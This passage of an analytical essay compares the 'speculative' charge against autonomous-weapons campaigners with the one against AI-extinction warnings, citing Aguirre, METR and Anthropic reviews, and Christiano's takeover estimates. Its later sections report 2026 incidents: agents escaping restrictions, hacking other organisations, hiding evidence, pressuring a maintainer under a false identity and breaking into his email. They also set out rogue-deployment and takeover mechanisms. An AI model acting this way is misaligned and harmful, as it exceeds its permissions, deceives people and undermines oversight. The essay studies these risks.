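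*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) connects this complaint to weapons. It argues that AI companies and safety groups used speculative existential risks, together with a supposed arms race against China, to justify abandoning long-established safety standards for military systems. If so, the warnings not only distracted from military AI but also helped make it less safe. However, although fear of losing a race gives a government a reason to drop safety checks, fear of extinction, taken alone, is a reason to add them.

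Self-interest is a reason to check a claim carefully, but it does not make the claim false. It also explains only some of the signatures. Bengio was a university professor, and Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers. Stuart Russell, who also signed, had spent years asking governments to ban autonomous weapons, and no AI company stood to profit from such a ban.

### The Campaign's own "existential risk" and the Future of Life Institute

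Boyle reports that the Campaign, after dismissing the Terminator, warned that giving machines the power to decide over life and death was itself an existential risk. The article paraphrases this warning, so the exact wording is uncertain. The Campaign probably meant a threat to what makes people human, or to the moral limits on killing, since its other statements make similar arguments. Yet a group that uses the word "existential" this way can hardly object to the word itself. Kerstin Dautenhahn, a robotics researcher at the University of Waterloo, played down even these fears, telling AFP that "robots are not evil" but that programmers could make them do evil things.

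The Future of Life Institute worked on both autonomous weapons and the risk of human extinction from AI. In March 2023 it asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. It had already made "Slaughterbots" with Russell. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the ICRC and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Ministers at the forum called for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons.

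The Institute saw an arms race as the link between the two causes. Conn (2018), writing for the Institute in *The Risks Posed By Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, said that no weapons could yet specifically target people, but that experts expected the technology within a few years. Conn argued that the greatest risk was that one country's programme, or even the appearance of one, would start a global AI race. Countries and laboratories would then look for shortcuts around safety precautions. People who fear extinction worry about the same shortcuts, because a developer in a hurry is less likely to notice that a system has the wrong aims.

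### The case for caring about both

Many people who worried about extinction were not interested in autonomous weapons. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Institute, tried to change their minds in November 2020 with *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*. He posted it on LessWrong, a forum where people had long discussed the dangers of advanced AI, and on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

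Aguirre first argued that a treaty on these weapons would be practice for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Both problems involve rival states, military secrecy and machines that people may fail to control. In both, he wrote, the danger comes first from incompetent systems and later from competent ones. Military powers could learn to cooperate most easily on autonomous weapons, because most AI researchers already opposed an arms race in them and few companies were making money from them.

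He also put a price on the Institute's claim that small drones could become weapons of mass destruction. Aguirre supposed that a drone would cost $100 to make, that half would succeed and that delivery would double the cost:

$100 ÷ 0.5 × 2 = $400 for each death

At that price, enough drones to kill 100,000 people would cost $40 million and might fit in a shipping container. But *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, a chapter on global catastrophic risks, judges that autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term because of their cost and limits on production. The war in Ukraine has since weakened the point about production, but most of the drones there still need a pilot, while Aguirre's price was for drones that don't.

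His last argument concerned nuclear war. Suppose that a war between human armies would kill D soldiers, and that it has a probability p of leading to a nuclear exchange that kills M people. Machines could replace the soldiers and save all D of them, but would raise the probability to q. The machines then cost more lives than they save if:

(q − p) × M > D

Aguirre estimated that autonomous weapons would save tens of thousands of soldiers at most, and that a nuclear war would kill between one and seven billion people. With 50,000 soldiers saved and one billion people killed, the weapons would do more harm than good if they raised the chance of nuclear war by more than one in 20,000.

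The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally if the risk falls. If machines lowered the chance of nuclear war by one in 20,000, they would save another 50,000 lives on average, and nobody can measure so small a change in either direction. The argument therefore depends on the reasons for expecting the risk to rise. Aguirre's best reason was that armies would want their machines to be unpredictable to enemy machines. Two such machines facing each other might escalate a fight in ways neither side intended, too fast for people to stop.

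### Objections from people worried about extinction

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, doubted that a treaty would improve either military AI or the development of AGI, and feared that it would use up the goodwill needed for more important rules. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from work on science and engineering or from commercial services, in which case treaties about warfare might be the wrong tool. Companies that sell AI to the public have since built the leading systems, which supports his objection. He also thought it meaningless to require a human in the loop if that person only sat in an office pressing a button marked "confirm", which is close to what the reports about Lavender later described.

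Aguirre replied that the supply of goodwill was not fixed, and that one international agreement often made the next easier. He accepted that private companies might develop AGI, and that work on weapons would then set less of a precedent. But he wanted to prepare for several possibilities.

Oliver Habryka, who also runs the site, objected to the Institute's methods. He thought most regulation did more harm than good, and the Institute's viral films and strong rhetoric gave him little confidence that it had asked whether a treaty might backfire. He feared that if the Institute lost people's trust over weapons, it would have less influence when it came to more dangerous AI. Aguirre answered that having no treaty was also a policy, because armies would set their own rules, and that the proper comparison was with arms-control agreements such as the ban on biological weapons. His reply addresses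 the general objection to regulation better than the complaint about the Institute's rhetoric.

Other critics questioned whether the weapons were bad at all. Bogosian had already argued in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* that effective altruists should put no effort into a ban. A critic wrote under the other copy of Aguirre's post, in the discussion of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, that AGI would almost certainly make life-and-death decisions eventually, so people should work out how it ought to make them. Someone who expects machines to run much of the world may not see why weapons should be an exception. The Campaign considered it wrong to leave life-and-death decisions to machines and had been founded to prevent it.

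Some donors' advisers accepted Aguirre's concern but not his remedy. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for entrepreneurs who give to charity, describes the weapons as a possible path to nuclear war and even extinction. But it says that the largest organisations focus on humanitarian issues and neglect these strategic dangers, and that a ban is not the most practical solution. Founders Pledge advised donors to fund confidence-building measures between the states most likely to use the weapons, as well as research, instead. This advice was a more concrete threat to the Campaign's funding than headlines about superintelligence.

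## Whether the two charges of speculation stand or fall together

At the Geneva talks, governments that wanted to wait used much the same three-premise argument that critics later used against warnings of AI extinction.

| Step | Autonomous weapons | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| The thing people fear does not exist | No army has a lethal autonomous weapon | Nobody has built an AI that could overpower humanity |
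| Without an example, people know too little to act well | Nobody can write sound rules for a weapon they have not seen | Nobody can say how AI would kill everyone, or whether it could |
| Acting now does harm | Early rules could block useful technology | Talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms |
| So people should wait | No treaty yet | Deal with existing AI first |

Most of the right-hand column comes from a few paragraphs of *No need to wait for the future*, which Mittelstadt and Wachter, two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote after Geoffrey Hinton's warnings in 2023. They wrote that researchers were not on a path to machines that surpass human intelligence, "assuming such a thing is even possible". They also thought that dwelling on imagined catastrophes diverted attention from bias, misinformation, and the energy and water that computing consumes.

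Someone who rejects this argument about weapons can still accept parts of it about extinction. Whether the danger exists and whether acting early does harm are questions of fact, and the answers may differ for weapons and extinction. For example, a weapons treaty might leave civilian robotics alone, while talk of extinction might still distract legislators. The evidence of distraction is thin, but someone who believes in it can support the treaty without contradicting themselves.

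It is harder to accept the premise about ignorance in one case while rejecting it in the other. Before there were battlefield reports, campaigners agreed that the weapons did not exist but asked for a ban anyway, on the grounds that states can decide what to refuse without first seeing it work. If that is right, people can also refuse to build a machine that could overpower them without first seeing one. A campaigner who disagrees needs to explain why ignorance matters more in the case of AI, and could give four obvious reasons.

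### Working precursors

Machines that chose their own targets already existed in 2013. The Phalanx gun had defended ships against missiles since 1980, and the Harpy searched for radars and dived on them. Conn cited such machines as evidence in 2018 and pointed out that they already struck missiles and radars without a person making the final decision.

Engineers could turn a weapon that attacks radars into one that attacks people mainly by changing what its sensors looked for, and they seem to have tried. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* counts at least 24 models of loitering munition across 16 countries, and specifications suggest that at least 14 models can follow or attack an individual person. Manufacturers exaggerate what their weapons can do, but the campaigners had extrapolated in the right direction.

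Critics of the extinction warnings could say in 2023 that they saw no comparable precursor, because a chatbot that invented facts was not a small version of a machine that could overthrow governments. This was probably the best reason for treating the danger of extinction differently from that of killer robots.

People who warn of extinction can reply that the precursor of a takeover would be a system that gets round a restriction to finish its task, hides what it has done, or behaves better when it detects a test, rather than a small takeover. They could cite few such cases in 2023 and can cite many more now. A campaigner who relied on the lack of precursors therefore has to reconsider the question.

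### The need for new science

The weapons also required fewer assumptions about technology than superintelligence does. An article in The Conversation claimed that AI weapons had been possible since 2002 at the latest, when drones supposedly became able to select and fire on targets by themselves. That date is doubtful, because the armed drones of 2002 had pilots on the ground, but the Harpy, which could attack without a pilot, is older than that.

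However, the weapon campaigners most feared seemed to need new science. They doubted that any machine could tell a fighter from a civilian, but they asked for a ban without waiting for anyone to solve that problem.

Counting assumptions is still useful, because each one lowers the probability of the whole story. Suppose that the feared weapon requires two more developments, each with a 90 per cent chance, and that extinction requires five, each with a 60 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened:

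- weapon: 0.9² = 0.81
- extinction: 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

The numbers are invented, but a long chain of assumptions does quickly become unlikely. An unlikely disaster can still matter, since few people would board an aircraft with an 8 per cent chance of crashing. The calculation also covers only one route to disaster, and the total risk is higher if there are several. Campaigners can fairly say that extinction requires more assumptions and is therefore less probable than the weapons, but that is not a reason to call it fantasy.

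### A specific remedy

The Campaign asked for a treaty, which a government could accept or reject. Those who signed the 2023 extinction statement asked only that reducing the risk become a global priority. A warning with no proposed remedy gives officials nothing to act on, so this was a fair reason to listen to the Campaign first.

The signatories' allies did make more specific proposals. The Future of Life Institute had already asked for a six-month pause in training. In May 2024 twenty-five researchers, including Hinton, published a longer list in *Science*. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* summarises it. The researchers wanted governments to license exceptionally capable systems, to make developers demonstrate safety, and to adopt policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". The requirements would relax if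 progress slowed.

A rule that takes effect only when a specified condition is met is a good answer to the premise that too little is known about a future danger. Governments can write the rule early, and it imposes little burden unless the danger gets close. The governments that urged patience in Geneva never proposed such a condition for autonomous weapons.

It is hard to know when the trigger has been met. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, examined the AI company Anthropic's argument that its July 2026 models posed little risk through automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold. If specialists with private data cannot be sure whether a threshold has been crossed, a treaty's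 inspectors would struggle to tell too.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a narrower proposal in November 2026. He wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he fears, China could steal a very capable system halfway through development, and the companies would feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

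That is about as specific as the Campaign's demand in 2013, but it mainly gives people more time. Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. An army that never builds an autonomous weapon needs no method for controlling it, and neither would a world that never built superintelligence. But that world might also give up the medicines and wealth superintelligence could bring, so governments would see refusing it as a much greater sacrifice than giving up one class of weapon.

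### Avoiding rules and redirecting them

Russia called the talks speculative to resist rules, while paying for research on military robots. Noel Sharkey and Joy Buolamwini made a similar charge against warnings of AI extinction, but they wanted more rules, on policing software and other systems already in use. If a government takes their advice, it regulates AI companies now, and some of what it learns may help later.

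This is a good reason to trust their motives more than Russia's, but it doesn't settle whether ignorance justifies delay, since governments and campaigners can be right or wrong about that whatever their motives. Redirecting concern to another danger wasn't new either. Robert Work, the former Pentagon official, had told the Campaign to worry about AI in nuclear command instead.

People who warn of extinction can add that rules for present harms may miss the danger they fear. A law against biased hiring software applies when an employer uses the software, so it does not cover an unreleased model that a company uses internally to write its own code. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines such internal systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, because an AI could cause serious trouble there before any customer had seen it.

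### The size of the harm

Those who warn of extinction also have a reply that does not depend on any of these differences. If a harm is large enough, it deserves attention even when people know little about it. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent risk of human extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). With about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is:

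0.10 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000,000

If the chance of extinction were one in 10,000, the expected death toll would still be 800,000. Human Rights Watch used a milder version of this reasoning when it appealed to the precautionary principle in 2015, so campaigners against killer robots cannot easily reject it altogether. But that principle concerned harms that were likely as well as serious, so a critic can accept it and still deny that extinction is likely.

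Multiplying the probability of extinction by eight billion lives can justify almost anything. A one-in-a-million chance gives 8,000 expected deaths, whether the probability came from evidence or was made up. People can also use the same calculation to support opposite policies, each starting from a guess. One person can say that a pause might save humanity, another that a pause would let a reckless government build the AI first, and a general could claim that only autonomous weapons could defeat a rogue AI.

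Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that were often unsubstantiated, including speculative calculations of catastrophe.

A more modest version of the argument holds. There must first be some reason, apart from the stakes, to think the danger could arise in a way that people can describe. The size of the danger then helps determine how much effort it deserves, and critics should weigh that effort against the burden of a particular measure. Justifying an inspection of AI laboratories takes much less evidence than justifying a worldwide halt.

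For years the American government has required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Daniel Carpenter (2026) wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would work best for disasters well short of extinction. Insurers can compare an imagined bombing with real ones, but human extinction has no precedent and would leave nobody to make a claim.

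### Inconsistency and changing sides

A person can consistently support a ban on autonomous weapons and dismiss warnings of extinction from AI, just as they can support one drug trial and oppose another. They would be inconsistent only if they relied on a principle in one case and denied it in the other, with no relevant difference between the cases.

If Sharkey meant his 2023 complaint about risks that did not yet exist as a general rule, it would also have applied to his own Campaign in 2013, when its leaders described the weapons as future ones. But he may have meant only that he had seen no plausible mechanism or precursor for those risks. That would be consistent, because the weapons had both. WILPF and Project Ploughshares seemed to disagree, but disagreement among members does not make a coalition inconsistent.

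Kritski and Almeida (2026) come closer to a contradiction because they take both positions in one article, *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*. They write that the fear of weapons selecting targets without meaningful human control "should not be dismissed as alarmism", but that their subject is not "the fantasy of machines deciding to exterminate humanity". Yet they rely on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that modern technology threatened the continuity of human life and that people should guide themselves by anticipating danger. If they applied his advice evenly, they would imagine the loss of control too. They could answer that extreme harm from people using AI is more likely, but they give no argument for calling the other danger a "fantasy".

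Some critics reject the extinction warnings because of where the ideas came from. A 2015 Popular Science article, *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*, complained that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had argued about AI with "the language and logic of science fiction". In May 2026, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi made a more scholarly version of the complaint in *AI as Social Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They trace today's debates to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in the 1990s about machines that would suddenly surpass humanity, and call it a scandal that this dream still shapes discussion.

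The history is useful, but campaigners are badly placed to use it as a refutation, because they spent years telling governments that a resemblance to *The Terminator* was no argument against a treaty. Jan Brauner, an Oxford computer scientist who co-wrote the *Science* article, listed killer drones alongside AIs that evade attempts to switch them off as risks that "may seem like science fiction". He observed that spaceflight and nuclear weapons had moved from fiction to reality within years. His examples show only that an idea's origin in fiction doesn't settle whether it will become real, since other fictional ideas, such as time travel, have stayed fictional.

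People may also change their minds for good reasons. Someone who called extinction speculative in 2023 because there were no precursors, and stopped in 2026 because they thought some had appeared, would have applied the same standard both times.

### What AI agents did in 2026

The new cases involve AI agents that can use computers themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In an anniversary essay with Duncan Sabien (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), they report that agents began escaping their restrictions inside OpenAI in May and reached the internet, and that agents began hacking other companies in July. The essay also describes swarms of agents that cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

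Its writers have a thesis to defend, but Benton (2026) also reports, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, that hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Benton was about to join METR, which had investigated the attack.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's own Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests of hacking ability that one outside partner had built. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

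A model that believes it is attacking a practice network has little reason to stop, so these incidents are better evidence of careless testing than of bad aims. A test by the UK AI Security Institute is harder to explain this way. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

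In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) relates Christiano's account of an agent that posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. According to Christiano, the agent hid the evidence, used a false identity to press a human maintainer who was blocking the code to accept it, and broke into the maintainer's email.

This was also a test, run without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models, and the agent was pursuing the goal its testers had set. But people who warn of extinction have long expected a capable system to treat human objections as obstacles to an ordinary task, even if it has no hatred of people, and the agent did so on a small scale.

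When shown a working weapon, officials in Geneva could always answer that it was merely automated. Critics of the extinction warnings could now similarly dismiss any incident as a test or a configuration error. They may be right each time, as they were about the four Claude cases, but critics who can always give such an answer should say in advance what would count as a precursor.

### What the evaluators concluded

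The companies' formal assessments remained fairly reassuring. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led to catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Outside reviews became more critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe.

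In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed whether agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. People who looked for it and tried to stop it should therefore have succeeded. METR expected the agents' ability to make such a deployment robust to grow substantially within months.

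These reviews also have weaknesses. Companies could leave the *Frontier Risk Report* exercise without anyone announcing it, and METR admits that it sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. Such arrangements probably make the published findings milder than those of a fully independent review.

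AI agents have now taken several steps towards a loss of control by getting round restrictions, deceiving people, breaking into computers and working in groups. No documented agent has taken the steps that would make the loss permanent: none has withstood a determined effort to remove it, or controlled the power stations and factories it would need to keep running without people. The Harpy was a closer precursor to killer robots than these agents are to an AI that could cause extinction, because it already searched for, chose and attacked a target. After the incidents of 2026, critics can no longer object that there is nothing to study, but the incidents do not show how probable extinction is.

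### Christiano's warning

Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, offered figures anyway. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length from three lectures he gave in Toronto a week before the Review Conference opened in Geneva. He began by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and make the decisions that humans make today, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military.

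If companies develop AI as fast as possible, Christiano considers this "something like a coin flip" over three years. He puts the risk for the next year at about 10 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Taken together, and ignoring any difference in how fast he assumes development will go, the two figures imply a rising risk r in each of the later years:

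0.9 × (1 − r)² = 0.5, so r ≈ 0.25

These are one expert's judgements, and nobody can check them against past takeovers. They deserve some weight because Christiano used to expect AI to develop gradually and safely, as Semafor notes, and because he proposes that companies, including the one whose foundation he helps to oversee, stop part of their work. That proposal fits poorly with the suspicion that such warnings are advertising.

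He also described a mechanism, which critics of the 2023 statement had rightly demanded. In Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he explains that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether they were seeing a dangerous AI or a government abusing its power. This is more plausible than an army of robots, since people already turn against each other over smaller disagreements. It doesn't explain how the AI would keep its allies once they understood what they were helping.

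An AI takeover would not necessarily cause extinction. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during one, or soon afterwards if survivors could not keep the environment habitable. He also considered the case in which people survive but no longer govern themselves. That would still count as an existential risk, but headlines about everyone dying go further than his argument.

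### Whether institutions will set the pace

On 10 November, the day after Christiano's first lecture, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than its capabilities will. For example, a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however fast an AI designs it. In 2025, two of them had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that people should not treat AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species.

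Kapoor and colleagues' argument differs from the charge of speculation because they do not tell anyone to wait for an example. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they want to measure progress towards it for early warning. They also want societies to become more resilient, with alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) as one defence among several.

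The evidence on automated research is mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing the research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

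Kapoor and colleagues had papers written by leading AI agents reviewed by experts, who clearly rejected them. The researchers see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended tasks. Both findings could be true, since a company can speed up its research by automating the checkable parts.

Slow institutions protect better against harm from an AI they choose to adopt than against an AI that acts without permission. A hospital that is cautious about adopting an AI delays any harm from using it. The maintainer in the British test had adopted nothing and had tried to refuse, but the agent broke into the maintainer's email. An AI that ignores permission does not have to wait for organisations to change, though it would still need electricity, hardware and probably human help, most of which institutions control. Kapoor and colleagues' case for resilience therefore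 applies better to a hostile AI than their prediction about pace does, because backups and secure networks do not depend on the attacker's cooperation.
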